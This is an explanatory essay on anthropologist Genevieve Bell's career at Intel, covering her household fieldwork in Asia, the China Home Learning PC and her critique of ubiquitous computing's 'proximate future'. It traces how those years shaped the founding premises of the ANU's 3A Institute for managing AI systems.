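# Genevieve Bell's Intel career and how it shaped the ANU 3A Institute's approach

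## What did Intel employ an anthropologist to do?

Genevieve Bell is an Australian cultural anthropologist who worked for Intel, the American chipmaker, from 1998 to 2017. In September 2017 she founded the Autonomy, Agency and Assurance Innovation Institute (the 3A Institute, or 3Ai) at the Australian National University (ANU), in partnership with Data61, the digital research arm of Australia's national science agency, CSIRO. The institute aimed to create a new applied science for managing systems that use artificial intelligence (AI). Bell had spent the previous 18 years explaining people to engineers. To judge whether the institute simply continued that work, we first need to know what her job at Intel was.

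Bell spent part of her childhood at her mother's anthropological field sites in central and northern Australia, according to Scientific American's *Intel Sees a Future Where We Will Form “Relationships” with Our Gadgets*. Her father was an engineer, according to the Computer History Museum's *Genevieve Bell*. She earned her first degree at Bryn Mawr College in Pennsylvania in 1990 and a doctorate in cultural anthropology at Stanford in 1998. Lee writes in *Genevieve Bell*, a profile for Stanford's anthropology newsletter, that her focus was Native American studies and ethnohistory.

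Bell's move to Intel came about by chance. In the version she gave for the Forté Foundation's *Globetrotting anthropologist Genevieve Bell telling stories that matter*, a man who worked in high tech got talking to her in a Palo Alto bar, then rang every anthropology programme in the Bay Area asking after a redheaded Australian. Intel offered her a job at the first interview, and she accepted later that week, after realising that she had the same plans for the coming term as for every other. According to Lee, her future managers were vague about what they might do with her.

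Intel had hired an ethnographer. Ethnographers study how people live by observing and talking with them in their own settings, usually over long periods. User experience research is narrower. Its practitioners study what people want from a product and how they find using it, to guide its design. An ethnographer can work for months with no product in mind, whereas a user experience researcher is always working towards at least a possible future product. Bell's posts at Intel moved from ethnography towards user experience research, although her teams continued to do both.

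### Why a chipmaker wanted social scientists

Bell was not the first anthropologist in the computer industry. In 1979, Xerox hired an anthropology student at its Palo Alto research centre to help engineers make copiers easier to use, according to Fortune's *Genevieve Bell* (2010). But while Xerox sold copiers to the people who used them, Intel sold processors to computer makers, so its engineers had little control over what a family saw on the screen.

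Intel wanted to increase demand for personal computers. In the 1990s the PC was starting to move from the office into the home, and nobody was sure what people would do with it there, as Bell told Dianna Miller in the interview *On Culture and Interaction Design* (2011). Households, unlike offices, don't buy computers for tasks that somebody has already defined. Bell remembered the company slang for the social scientists' job as "finding new users and new usages". *Consumerization and Renewing Peoples and Practices Research* (2009), a conference paper by Intel researchers, gives the same account. It traces the work to Intel Architecture Labs, an engineering organisation that ran from 1991 to 2001 and aimed to increase demand for personal computers by extending what they could do. According to the paper, a few psychologists and engineers, and later anthropologists, began trying fieldwork there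 to criticise and inspire the engineers' inventions.

Intel was using design ethnography before Bell arrived. Salvador and Mateas (1997) taught the method to other professionals in a half-day tutorial, *Design Ethnography*, and said it had begun at Intel and Tektronix Laboratories within the previous three years. They argued that usability testing improves a nearly finished product and requirements analysis settles the features of a product already chosen, but neither helps if the whole class of product doesn't fit into people's lives. So they went into the field earlier, when the company had picked a group of people, such as families with children, but had no product concept. They used what they saw to model a family's typical day in terms of space, time and communication. From this model they derived product ideas and questioned whether a box with a keyboard and screen suited family life.

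Bell's own brief was much vaguer. She told the journalist Alexis Madrigal that her boss wanted help with two things. The first was women, and when Bell asked which women, her boss said all of them. In the Forté Foundation version, she points out that there are 3.2 billion women on the planet, and her boss replies that it would be great to know what they want. The second half of the brief appears in a 2025 profile on the blog Humerus Revelations, according to which Intel had also chosen Bell for expertise on the "rest of the world", meaning everywhere outside the American market.

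This anecdote is polished and rests on Bell's retelling, but the phrase in it was in real use at Intel. Ken Anderson, an ethnographer who joined the company in 2001, says in *The Rise of Ethnography at Intel* (Kenyon, 2006) that managers also asked him to study trends in "the US and the rest of the world". His group worked to persuade colleagues to stop saying it, because the rest of the world contained several markets that differed from the American one. Bell also lacked the expertise the job called for, since all her fieldwork had been in American communities. Intel knew too little about anthropology to see why that might matter and proposed to send her to Italy, which she found liberating.

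No one could have carried out this brief literally, but in practice it let Bell study almost anyone Intel's engineers did not already picture as a user. It also lasted more than a decade. When an interviewer for the Rotman School of Management's *Genevieve Bell* asked for her findings on women, Bell had just finished compiling figures for 2011.

### The posts, and what each allowed

Bell started in Oregon as a researcher in the small social science group that took the name People and Practices Research. According to the researchers' own history, Intel's Corporate Technology Group replaced Intel Architecture Labs only in 2001, so an official-sounding biography reposted by the blog computersakki (2010) must be wrong to place Bell's group within the Corporate Technology Group in 1998. People and Practices Research was still small in 2004, with 11 members, according to antropologi.info's *When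 cultures shape technology*.

People and Practices Research studied questions well ahead of any product, often with academic partners, which gave Bell time for long fieldwork abroad. Her Inside Asia project covered 100 households in seven countries, according to Experientia's *The role of ethnographic research in driving technology innovation*. She told Lee that she also said yes to every request from colleagues, and so spent many hours explaining to engineers why people were important.

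In the mid-2000s Intel created new business groups for the home, for health and for emerging markets. Each wanted its own ethnographers, and about half of People and Practices Research left to join them. Bell went to the Digital Home Group, where in 2005 she set up Intel's first User Experience Group. (EOAS's *Bell, Genevieve*, an entry in the Encyclopedia of Australian Science and Innovation, dates this post from 2010, but Stanford's *Genevieve Bell* (2009) already gives her the title.) Her staff now included designers and human factors engineers, and she had a say in product strategy and definition as well as in research. The group worked on television, and Bell described the job to DTiNews as teaching Intel to love TV. She said her team was to find out what people valued about watching it, and Intel was to develop its chips on that basis instead of treating the television as a future PC.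 Intel made her an Intel Fellow, a senior technical rank, in 2008.

The largest change came on 30 June 2010, when Intel (2010) announced a new division of its central laboratories, Interaction and Experience Research (IXR), with Bell at its head. Justin Rattner, the chief technology officer, explained, "Better technology isn't enough these days." Intel's chips were going into televisions, handhelds, cars and signs, and the company knew less about what people wanted from those than from a PC. In late 2011 Bell told Miller that the group had nearly one hundred researchers, from ethnographers and interaction designers to computer scientists and physicists. She now had engineers on her own staff who could build things, whereas at People and Practices Research she had needed to persuade engineers in other departments.

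Intel made Bell a vice president in 2014. Webstock's conference biography, *Genevieve Bell*, lists her as a vice president while she was still in the laboratories, where her group had become User Experience Research. The same year, she moved to the Corporate Strategy Office to direct a unit that Willamette Week's *Hotseat* calls Corporate Sensing & Insights. Her research there was for the people who decided the company's future direction.

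Bell's last title at Intel was Senior Fellow, but the sources disagree about when she received it. She was still an Intel Fellow on 30 June 2015, when Bashor (2015) announced a talk by her in *Intel’s Genevieve Bell to Give CS Distinguished Lecture*. She was already a Senior Fellow, the first woman to reach that rank, when iTnews' *ANU poaches Intel's Dr Genevieve Bell* (2017) reported her departure early in 2017, so 2016 is by far the most likely year for her promotion. The 2017 date in the EOAS chronology probably marks when she began holding the title alongside her ANU chair, since she kept the Intel title when she left.

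### From the field to the prototype

Bell described the working procedure to Scientific American. A researcher first reported what the team had seen in the field, and the team considered what the way people lived implied for a device. The team then turned those implications into prototypes, which could be illusions ("smoke and mirrors"), sketches or fully working objects. An engineer could then ask what it would take to manufacture the device. If the prototype was an illusion, somebody had to invent a technology or force an existing one to do an unfamiliar job. Sometimes the process ran the other way, and a scientist began with a component that everyone used for one purpose and asked what else it might do.

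Anderson told Kenyon that an ethnographer inside a company also has to study the company itself, because it won't use a finding that doesn't fit how its people think. For the same reason, he thought it was a mistake to contract the work out. Bell seems to have decided independently that she needed to study Intel. She treated her first year there as fieldwork, sitting in meetings she could not follow and writing down her questions.

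The best documented case is the China Home Learning PC of 2005. The design scholar Dori Tunstall, quoted in 88 Bar's *Design + anthropology + China = parent lock PC?*, says that Bell's team interviewed and watched Chinese families with school-age children, and found that parents had high hopes for their children's education but saw the computer as a distraction from learning Mandarin. This was a problem for Intel, which wanted to sell PCs to these families. The parents needed to be able to tell, without standing over the child, whether the child was using the computer for schoolwork, and a faster machine would not win them over.

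The design addressed this with a physical lock and key. Education mode restricted the child to schoolwork, while open mode allowed games and the web. A parent could see from across the room which mode was on. The finished machine also had a tablet monitor with pen input, according to an Intel release on Scoop, *Intel Drives Growth Through Localised Solutions*. Experientia also mentions voice matching to coach children in Mandarin and English. Intel needed a partner to make the PC, and a Chinese manufacturer launched it early in 2005.

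Tunstall's account is partly a reconstruction, and she writes that Intel "may have followed" the approach she sets out. Intel was also not the only company exploring the idea. The designer who posted her account on 88 Bar had worked on something similar at Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing, and had come to think that designers should encourage parents and children to talk instead of giving the parents a lock. Still, an observation in people's homes did lead to a piece of hardware. Three separate accounts describe a physical key that set the PC's mode, and two of them, Tunstall's and Intel's own release, trace it to parents' concerns.

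### Did Bell change the company?

Official biographies make a much larger claim. According to the one on computersakki, Bell "fundamentally changed how Intel envisions, plans, and develops its platforms". The Computer History Museum's version is that she "fundamentally altered the way Intel envisions and plans its future products". The wording is so similar that the two texts almost certainly share an origin, probably Intel, so they count as a single source.

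Executives said similar things in the press. Stephen Pawlowski, who led research on chip architecture, told Fortune that Bell's team made engineers think differently. Diane Bryant, the head of the data centre business, credited Bell's organisation, then about 100 researchers, with a shift in the company's "mind-set", in a New York Times profile excerpted by Marshall University (2014). Neither named a decision that would have gone differently without Bell. Both were senior and had no obvious need to flatter her, but they were speaking for publication about an employee whom Intel liked to put on stage. Fortune does link her work to the cheap, low-power Atom chips and to Intel's move into smart television. The television link is credible because that was Bell's job. For Atom, Fortune reports only that Bell had argued for attention to poorer markets and that Intel was now pursuing them.

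The strongest evidence on the other side comes from the same New York Times profile. In a passage reproduced in Afflictor's *The Company Now Looks To Consumer Happiness As A Starting Point*, Bryant says that Bell's team was among those that forecast the rise of mobile devices early on, but that Intel did not make it a priority. The forecast was probably the most important thing a group studying everyday technology could have told a chipmaker in those years. PC makers still accounted for $33 billion of Intel's $52.7 billion revenue in 2013.

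Bell's fellow ethnographers also described their influence more modestly than the biographies do. In 2006 Anderson counted about two dozen ethnographers among 91,000 employees. He told Kenyon that ethnography was having an impact on Intel's culture but would not accept that it "has had" one, and he still attended meetings where people asked what ethnography was. Three years later *Consumerization and Renewing Peoples and Practices Research* reported that in many ways its researchers had been shaped by the business "rather than doing the shaping". One of their parent laboratories had closed, they had lost half their staff, and another reorganisation was under way as they wrote. This testimony deserves more weight than the profiles because the ethnographers had good reason to advertise their success.

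Bell was one of several researchers who built the practice. Tony Salvador co-founded the People and Practices group and, according to his Intel biography, played a key part in designing the classmate PC. In 1997, the year before Intel hired Bell, he and Mateas claimed to have affected the company's long-term and strategic planning. Anderson managed People and Practices Research after Bell's early years there. Maria Bezaitis, a scholar of French literature who became an Intel Fellow, led research programmes on personal data and on AI, according to Billington's interview with her. Bell said on the day she took charge of IXR that the new group would build on 15 years of research, which dates the start of that research to about 1995.

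Bell's own contribution was to expand this work and raise its standing within Intel. Under her, a group of about a hundred people, with engineers and a workshop, succeeded one of about a dozen social scientists, and an anthropologist reached the office where Intel set its strategy. That is a considerable achievement inside an engineering company, even if Intel still earned most of its money from the PC.

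## What did Bell conclude about technology in everyday life?

Bell's main conclusion was that people fit new technology into the lives they already lead, and that those lives vary from place to place far more than American designers had assumed. According to Zuckerman's notes on one of her talks (*geneviene bell complicates the mobile phone*, 2007), she also held that behaviour changes much more slowly than technology, and more slowly than technologists would like. By then her research covered at least 300 homes in 15 countries.

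### A hundred households

The core of this research was Inside Asia, which Bell began in autumn 2001. Bell (2005), in *The age of the thumb*, lists the 19 cities: Singapore, and three each in India, Malaysia, Indonesia, China, South Korea and Australia. She planned to visit at least five homes in each city, which fits the final figure of 100. (Notes on a talk she gave at Intel, *Cultural Perspectives on Asia* (2004), have 19 countries, evidently a slip for 19 cities.)

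In *Satu Keluarga, Satu Komputer (One Home, One Computer)*, Bell (2006) describes how she studied computers, phones and the internet using the anthropologist George Marcus's idea of following one kind of object through different places. She interviewed families at home, photographed and listed their devices, and watched people in shops and other public places. Specialists on each area joined her in the field and helped interpret what they saw. She chose urban middle-class households, so the study can't show how most Indians or Indonesians lived. She told her Intel audience in 2004 that the sample wasn't strictly random, but that the results seemed typical when she compared them with about 10,000 other interviews.

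American designers tended to picture a detached house with a small family and reliable electricity. Bell, Blythe and Sengers, in *Making by Making Strange* (2005), offer the Mok family of Singapore as a contrast. Three generations of Moks lived in two adjoining flats and had knocked down the wall between the kitchens so they could look after the grandparents. The average household in urban India had more than five people in slightly under three rooms, while the average American household had about 2.5 people, usually in more than four.

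People also wanted different things from a home. Americans tended to tell Bell that their home was their castle, according to a 2004 Economist article quoted in Granneman's *Ways different cultures view technology* (2006). In Asia she more often heard about harmony, simplicity or humility from people who disliked noisy or showy gadgets.

The personal computer fitted awkwardly into these homes. Families displayed the television in the living room, where they gathered, but often kept the desktop PC in a bedroom under a cloth. In India it was invariably in the parents' bedroom, where the mother controlled who used it. Many machines ran pirated software and needed frequent rebooting. One woman with a job, a daughter and a dinner to cook told Bell, "I don't have time to baby-sit a computer." Men were the main users, and grandparents who couldn't read English often needed a grandchild to go online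 for them. National statistics on computer ownership don't show these divisions because they count a household as connected if anybody in it is.

Phones were easier to absorb, partly because people could share them. Benazir, a Malaysian teenager, had the family phone at weekends and after school, and her mother used it the rest of the time. It rang regularly for both of them. Bell and her co-authors summed up the lesson as "The user is plural." A designer who assumes that each phone has one owner won't think about how two people might keep their calls and messages apart.

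Designers had left out religion more completely than any other subject. Bell (2006), in *No More SMS from Jesus*, describes a young woman in Guangzhou who paid a monk to bless her mobile phone before Chinese New Year so she could wear it close to her body without fear of harm. In two Malaysian cities, families burned paper phones and prepaid cards to update their ancestors' equipment. A handset launched in the Middle East in 2003 pointed its owner towards Mecca and could disable itself during prayer. Bell thought the disabling feature challenged the common assumption that people always want to be connected.

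Bell also drew a design question from an Indian household. Every morning, the mother of a man named Tirumal painted white chalk designs outside the gate to protect the family and bring good fortune. Computer security is usually about repelling attackers, and Bell asked what engineers might build if they thought of protection as inviting good luck. It is hard to see how an engineer would use that question. Her broader point is stronger because she also had US figures from a Pew Internet and American Life Project survey, in which 64% of online Americans had used the internet for religious or spiritual purposes, more than had used it for banking.

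### Making homes strange to designers

In *Making by Making Strange*, Bell and two researchers in human-computer interaction turned such observations into a method. They took the idea of defamiliarisation from the Russian literary critic Viktor Shklovsky, who used the term for descriptions that make readers see a familiar thing as if for the first time. Designers have all lived in homes, so they rarely notice their own assumptions about them. Bell and her co-authors tried to expose these assumptions with a history of the American kitchen, a study of an English family and Bell's research on Asian households.

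The article states that British men do about twice as much housework as women, then reveals that the statistics are reversed and raises the question of what an iron would look like if manufacturers designed it mainly for men. It ends with a dozen statements for designers, including that efficiency is overrated and that not everyone has broadband. Several respond to the kitchens of the future then on show in company laboratories, where appliances corrected cooks who strayed from the recipe.

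Bell and her colleagues say that defamiliarisation is not a scientific method, which affects how much evidence it needs. A single family like the Moks is enough to show that an assumption about homes isn't universal, but a manufacturer can't infer from one family how many others are like it or what they would buy. Bell sometimes claimed more than such evidence supports, as when she and her colleagues contrasted American individualism with "most Asian cultures". Her own fieldwork gives reason to distrust such a large category, since in Indonesia alone, Muslim families and families of Chinese descent put the computer in different parts of the house.

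### The future that is always about to arrive

Bell's best-known argument came out of this fieldwork and concerns ubiquitous computing, or ubicomp, a research programme that aimed to spread computing through everyday objects and places. Mark Weiser and his colleagues began it at Xerox's Palo Alto laboratory in the late 1980s, and Weiser described it in Scientific American in 1991. In "Yesterday's tomorrows" (2007), Bell and Paul Dourish, a computer scientist at the University of California, Irvine, asked why researchers were still pursuing the same vision over 15 years later.

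Bell and Dourish began with the field's own publications. Of the 108 papers at the main ubicomp conference between 2001 and 2004, 47% were about a technological future that the researchers presented as close and inevitable. Almost a quarter of the papers from 2001 to 2005 cited Weiser's founding articles. Bell and Dourish called this the proximate future, meaning a future that people always describe as about to arrive and that draws attention away from the present. Typical phrases include "we are entering a period when". They thought this focus led researchers to overlook what people were already doing with computers, and let them treat present problems as details for somebody else to clean up later.

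Bell and Dourish thought there were two reasons ubiquitous computing seemed not to have arrived. Its followers would always be looking further ahead, so it could never arrive, and they hadn't recognised that it already had. Bell and Dourish used Singapore to show how both were true.

In 1992, months after Weiser's article, Singapore's National Computer Board published a plan to connect nearly every home, school and workplace. By the end of 2004, 92% of the population had a mobile phone. Since 1998, drivers had paid an electronic toll whenever they entered the business district on a weekday. A radio system identified a unit in the car and deducted the toll from a smart card, and displays at the edge of the zone showed the current price so that drivers could decide whether to enter. Within a year, individual vehicles were making fewer trips into the zone each day. During the SARS outbreak of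 2003, the government helped set up online shrines so that Chinese families could honour their ancestors without gathering in cemeteries.

This was computing built into the ordinary life of a city, as Weiser had predicted. He had imagined it making office workers more efficient, but in Singapore it was also used for road tolls, ancestor worship and state censorship. Bell and Dourish suggested that this difference was partly why ubicomp researchers had failed to recognise it. Their account relies heavily on official reports, including a censorship committee's description of its own work as collaborative, so it is better evidence of what Singapore had built than of how Singaporeans felt about it.

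Some researchers objected that mobile phones were not really ubiquitous computing, since coverage was patchy and standards were incompatible. Bell and Dourish replied that all infrastructure is like this, even after a century of use. In many poorer countries, people got their electricity mainly from car and truck batteries, and drivers in Ghana kept old European cars running with improvised repairs. By their argument, ubiquitous computing will never arrive if it has to work seamlessly to count.

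Dourish and Bell expanded the argument into a book, *Divining a Digital Future* (2011), about "myth" and "mess". They used "myth" to mean the stories about what a technology can do and whose needs it will meet, which motivate people to develop it. They did not mean that the stories were false. "Mess" is the practical reality, which includes cables, duct tape, regulators, standards committees, and the different ways that different groups use the same system. The book has chapters on privacy, mobility and domestic life.

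Nova (2007) reported in *Ubiquitous computing and foresight* that architects as well as ubicomp researchers were discussing the argument, and saw in it the general question of whether to design for what exists today or what could exist tomorrow. Experientia's *Ubiquitous computing is messy* notes that Antti Oulasvirta, a researcher in human-computer interaction, built on the article and likewise held that there were two ubicomps. Reeves (2012) was more cautious. He accepted that the field was mainly concerned with possible futures, but said the early visions had played an instrumental role and weighed the advantages of envisioning against its drawbacks.

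Reeves had a point, and some of Bell and Dourish's own evidence supports it. Singapore built its network because planners had imagined an "intelligent island" and set dates for it. South Korea, their other example, had announced in 2004 that it would become a ubiquitous society by 2010, a date still in the future when they wrote. So their criticism works best against undated visions that nobody checks against events. Bell had also written visions of the future herself. *No More SMS from Jesus* includes scenarios she prepared for a corporate exercise on computing in 2015, one of them about a family that maintains its ancestor hall online.

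In *After the Pandemic*, a public lecture in Australia, Bell (2021) repeated the warning about the proximate future but said she had come to appreciate the American view of the future as a space of possibility. She advised telling stories about the future that connect to the present and the past, while also changing the present.

### Broadband in South Australia

Between 2008 and 2010 Bell applied her method to public policy, studying broadband as a Thinker in Residence in South Australia. Under this scheme, the state government invited outside experts to study local problems and make recommendations. Bell talked to people around the state about what they did with a connection and what kept others from getting or using one, whereas debates about broadband usually concern how fast the network should be and how far it should reach.

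Her work with Dourish had already shown why coverage alone is a poor measure. In South Korea, then the world's leading broadband market, 86% of homes could connect to the internet but only 72% did. Intel could ignore a household that would never buy a PC, but a government that wants to put its services online has to know why such households stay offline.

### From interactions to relationships

In a 2013 talk published by EPIC, the conference for ethnographers in industry, Bell said she still did research to shape Intel's products. But she said the other part of her job, a conversation about how people make sense of technology, had become the more important part in recent years.

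That year she told Scientific American that people were moving from interactions with computers to relationships with them. She got the idea from a 48-second video of a Furby, a talking toy, chattering at Siri, Apple's voice assistant, which could listen as well as talk. Bell argued that once a device listens, people are no longer just giving it orders, because listening implies some give and take. She expected devices to learn their owners' voices and walks, combine this with their location and appointments, and begin to act for them without constant instruction. Her example of a good result was a phone that recognized she wanted coffee in New York but sent her to see a great work of art first.

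Bell had much less evidence for this claim than for the claims about Asian homes, because she was interpreting a video and forecasting from products that had just come out. Her language had also changed. She was now using "We are moving closer to a world where", the kind of phrase she and Dourish had collected as a symptom of the proximate future. Her forecast was still a good one. Software agents now carry out long tasks with little supervision, although they arrived later than the phones she was describing and use different technology.

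Intel presented similar ideas to software developers in September 2013. According to the company's release, Bell drew on more than 250,000 interviews in 45 countries to find that people want mobile technology to be truly personal, relieve them of hassles, help them stay in the moment and help them be their better selves. One demonstration phone used its microphone to work out who was nearby from their voices, then recommended restaurants to suit the group. Another recognised its owner by their walk and unlocked some of its functions. Bell said this could be an interesting model for security if the phone was safely under the control of its rightful owner. Her fieldwork suggests a difficulty that the release doesn't mention, since Benazir and her mother were both rightful owners of the same phone.

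Bell still insisted that local differences mattered. She told Scientific American that there had been several internets for at least a decade, even in their physical infrastructure. South Korean connections were fast in both directions, while Australian ones downloaded seven times faster than they uploaded, which made it easier to consume material than to make and share it. The European Union and the United States also had different rules on personal data. A device that acts for its owner would therefore have different information, and different limits on using it, in each place.

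In talks in 2016, her last full year at Intel, Bell applied this approach to AI, which she treated as both a technical agenda and a cultural category. The technical agenda is what engineers are trying to make machines do. The cultural category includes what people mean by intelligence and the stories they have told about artificial beings since long before there were computers. She had begun this work with Dourish in 2011, when they listed early AI and cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in machines, living things and societies) among the fields shaped by ideas about human action. If they were right, engineers who choose what an intelligent machine should do are also choosing between ideas about people, whether or not they notice.

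## How did the Intel years enter the institute's founding premises?

Bell took this view of AI to Canberra early in 2017, as the first of five people the ANU hired under its vice-chancellor's Entrepreneurial Fellows scheme. The university announced the 3A Institute, led by Bell and co-founded with Data61, as part of a new ten-year expansion of engineering and computer science, according to OpenGov Asia's *ANU announces 10-year plan to develop Artificial Intelligence capabilities*. Bell aimed to create a new applied science within five years, according to The Canberra Times' *Australian National University announces artificial intelligence expansion*.

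Bell's partners contributed to the founding ideas too. Brian Schmidt, the vice-chancellor, said the work would need anthropology, philosophy and economics as well as engineering. Adrian Turner, the head of Data61, wanted to build on Australia's strengths in cyber-physical systems, and the institute came to use that term for its whole subject. The term may have come from Data61, since Bell didn't use it when she listed AI, autonomous machinery and algorithms to The Canberra Times. In a cyber-physical system, software senses and acts on the physical world, as in a driverless car. The institute's definition, in Partnership on AI's *Autonomy, Agency and Assurance Innovation Institute (3A Institute)*, is narrower: "autonomous systems super-charged by Big Data, Internet of Things and Artificial Intelligence". It would exclude a car's anti-lock brakes, which sense and act but need no AI.

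### Three questions, then six

Bell liked to explain the institute's three concerns with a lift, partly because science fiction has no tradition of killer lifts. With an ordinary lift, the passenger presses a button and the lift comes. In some newer towers, passengers choose a floor before they get in, and there are no buttons inside. In Seriously Social's *Artificial Intelligence*, Bell explained that the software has tracked how people move around the building, so a lift may already be waiting at 11:30 when they go out for coffee.

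Autonomy is about whether the lift acts without step-by-step instruction. It does when it chooses where to wait, although people still tell it where to go. Agency is about the limits on what it may do. Bell asked how far a technical object gets "before it has to check in with us", according to Business & Finance. In a fire, for example, the lift should ignore ordinary calls and obey the firefighters. Assurance is about how people establish that the lift is safe and trustworthy. Inspectors already check cables and brakes, but somebody would also have to check who can see the records of when each person leaves the office.

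A lecturer who heard Bell present these questions objected in Higher Education Whisperer (2017) that none of them was new. The lecturer argued that machines had acted on their own for decades, that autonomous weapons had existed for over a century, and that engineers had always had to ask whether their work was safe. Agency also seemed to the lecturer to be the same question as autonomy. The lift example suggests that the two differ, because two lifts could run identical software and be equally autonomous on a normal day, while only one had a key that let firefighters take over. The lecturer was right that the questions were old, so their value depends on whether asking them together about a single system reveals something that separate specialists would miss.

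Driverless cars are a harder case. Shortly after one killed a pedestrian in Arizona, Bell (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Public Sector*, told public servants that such a car may need a person to take over within microseconds, much faster than anyone can start paying attention. A rule that gives the human the final say then does little to limit the car.

By October 2020, when she gave the TED talk *6 big ethical questions about the future of AI*, Bell had added three more questions. Khub's *Six ethical questions to ask when designing AI* lists them as how people interface with a system, which indicators show that it is working well, and what its "design intent" is. Video Highlight's summary, *6 big ethical questions about the future of AI*, lists the same three. The question about interfaces also covers communication between machines.

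Bell's 2018 talk had already supplied good examples for the other two, indicators and intent. For indicators, she cited German guidelines that judged autonomous cars by the safety of pedestrians, whereas a manufacturer might look first at the safety of the people inside. For intent, she imagined a government using AI to set fair salaries. If engineers trained the tool on past salaries, it would keep setting women's pay at 70 to 80 cents for every dollar paid to men. Because data describes the past, someone has to decide whether the tool should continue existing patterns or change them.

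### The argument from precedent

Bell used history to argue for a new applied science, saying that earlier waves of technology had required new kinds of trained people and that AI would too. In the lecture that Higher Education Whisperer described, she began with engineers becoming a profession in revolutionary Paris, then in Constantinople and Britain. Engineers managed systems, and the state certified and licensed them. She then discussed the Wharton School in Pennsylvania, the beginnings of AI as a discipline, and SILLIAC, an Australian computer of the 1950s. The writer who described the lecture did not follow the Wharton example, but since Wharton is a business school, Bell was probably arguing that large industrial firms had needed trained managers.

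In July 2018 Bell gave a public lecture at Trinity College Dublin titled *Managing the Machines* (2018). That September she summarized the argument for Paredes in *The anthropologist asking critical questions around AI*, asking what came next after electrical engineers and computer engineers.

Bell usually compared AI to steam. She told the public servants that it was "no more and no less than the steam engine", and that people were failing to discuss the trains and boats it would power. A railway also needs track, signals, timetables and rules about who may cross the line. On this view, somebody who understands only the engine, or only the algorithm, can't make the whole system safe.

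The Boyer Lectures, an annual series on Australia's national broadcaster, gave Bell a much larger audience in October 2017. In one of the four lectures, *Fast, smart and connected*, she used the origins of the typewriter, the robot and electricity to show that new technologies change life, but rarely as people expect. According to the ANU's abstract for *Boyer Lectures* (Bell, 2017), she also interviewed pioneers of computing and drew on her own time in Silicon Valley. She wanted Australians to know that their country had helped make the history of computing. A passage in *Reimagining the Design Week keynote for a COVID era* (ANU School of Cybernetics, 2021) shows why this mattered to her. She asked whether Australians wanted to be Australian in a data-driven world or "just another colony".

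This history shows that societies can create technical professions on purpose, but it is weaker support for the claim that AI needs a separate one. In *Why we need a cybernetic future*, Bell (2020) wrote that the rise of railways required engineers to scale steam engines safely. But by her own account, engineering was already a profession in the 1790s, some thirty years before the first public steam railway. The railways extended an existing profession, and software engineers might extend theirs to AI in the same way. Bell's examples are also selective, since the typewriter created a huge number of jobs without leading anyone to found a profession for its safety.

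Licensing is another difficulty. In its statement of aims in the ANU repository, the institute promised a "first wave of certified practitioners". A university can award certificates, but only a government can bar uncertified people from the work, and the engineers in Bell's history owed much of their authority to that restriction.

Bell had a better argument, which did not depend on steam engines. She wrote in 2020 that lawyers were trying to regulate technologies they didn't understand, while engineers were putting autonomous vehicles on the road without understanding the social and political context of transport. If she was right, each profession knows only part of the system and nobody is responsible for the whole. A new profession is one remedy, but mixed teams or broader training for existing professionals might also work.

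In 2017 and 2018, Bell called what she was building a new applied science. By November 2019, in *Reflecting on 2 years of the 3A Institute*, Bell (2019) was calling it "a new branch of engineering to manage artificial intelligence safely to scale". In 2020 the aim was to take AI "safely, sustainably and responsibly to scale", and in 2021 she described this as her purpose from the start. By scale she meant AI spreading into many ordinary machines and making decisions that affect people's lives. She explicitly excluded machines with general intelligence. Calling the field engineering tied it more closely to her historical argument, because engineers have a recognised duty to protect the public.

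### Which premises came from Intel?

Bell connected the institute's premises to her work at Intel most clearly for the idea that people come before devices. In 2018 she said that her job at Intel had always been to put people into the process of imagining and building technology, and that she wanted to take that conversation forward at the ANU. She also applied the idea to the history of industry, complaining that a World Economic Forum diagram of the four industrial revolutions left out the humans, according to Business & Finance.

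Bell had once visited families and listed their devices, but by then her subject had shifted from devices to data. She told the same audience that the story had begun to look different two or three years earlier, probably while she still worked full-time at Intel. She illustrated the change in her 2018 talk with the robotic vacuum cleaner. The head of the company that made the Roomba had said that its machines could map the homes they cleaned and that some could identify the furniture.

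Bell also explicitly drew a lesson from a failure at Intel. Around 2003 her team returned from Tokyo and described how people used the services of DoCoMo, a Japanese phone company, and their phones. Customers could already find nearby shops, maps and possible dates, and young women kept photographs of friends inside their phones' battery cases. Intel's senior leaders dismissed this as Japanese weirdness. Bell told the public servants in 2018 that people might be dismissing early signs of AI in the same way. This is one reason she was interested in lifts and vacuum cleaners, since she wanted people to examine the automated systems they already had. It is also her reply to the proximate future, as she opened the talk by saying that AI was "always just a little bit over the time horizon".

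Bell plainly came to the ANU with the idea that AI is culture as well as technology. Months before she moved, she was already exploring what people mean by machine intelligence in *Artificial intelligence* (2016), a keynote that Intel sponsored. Intel's influence on the idea is inferred from this timing, since she doesn't credit the company and any anthropologist might have had the idea. The title of her live Boyer Lecture also had a precedent from her Intel years. She gave a talk called *Being Human in a Digital World* in 2014, and in the 2017 lecture she asked what it was to be human, "and Australian", in a digital world.

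The link is weaker for the premise that there are many possible futures. In her 2021 essay *Touching the future*, Bell wrote that there is "not one AI so much as many". UNSW's description of her lecture on decolonising AI, *Fay Gale Lecture* (2018), calls the 1956 definition of AI the product of a particular time and place. She and Dourish had treated Weiser's vision of ubiquitous computing similarly, and her Asian fieldwork had shown her how much one country's assumptions can leave out. But the examples in *Touching the future* are artists, cyberneticians and Aboriginal engineers, and the essay never mentions the households. In *After the Pandemic*, Bell thanked Dourish and her Intel colleagues for the collaborations behind her work, but did not say which ideas those collaborations had led to.

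The question about indicators probably has Intel roots too. In 2005, Bell and her co-authors told designers that efficiency was overrated. In 2018, she asked whether efficiency and productivity were the right measures for AI, and described a Royal Shakespeare Company production of *The Tempest* that used live motion capture to make the spirit Ariel fly. She said the theatre had enough computing power to keep a space shuttle in orbit, and that the company had used it to make magic. This link is also inferred, because she did not connect the two arguments.

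In *After the Pandemic*, Bell credited the idea of asking questions before solving problems to a member of her staff, who proposed it in a very early conversation about the work at the ANU. The idea sounds like an ethnographer's habit, and Bell had spent her first year at Intel writing down what she didn't understand. Her testimony is stronger evidence than this resemblance, so this premise has no Intel link. ANU School of Cybernetics' *Building a new branch of engineering* (2020) also credits the varied disciplines of staff and students, including geographers, political scientists and computer scientists, with shaping the institute.

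### What Bell set against Silicon Valley

Some of Bell's premises were a reaction to the world around Intel. In *After the Pandemic* she accused Silicon Valley of a "sometimes-wilful denial of the past". In *Touching the future* she wrote that people there constantly tell stories about the future while erasing, rewriting or forgetting earlier ones. She wrote that when she returned to Australia, she wanted "some different pasts and some different touchstones". She states the link here too, but in this case she was trying to correct a fault she saw in the Valley.

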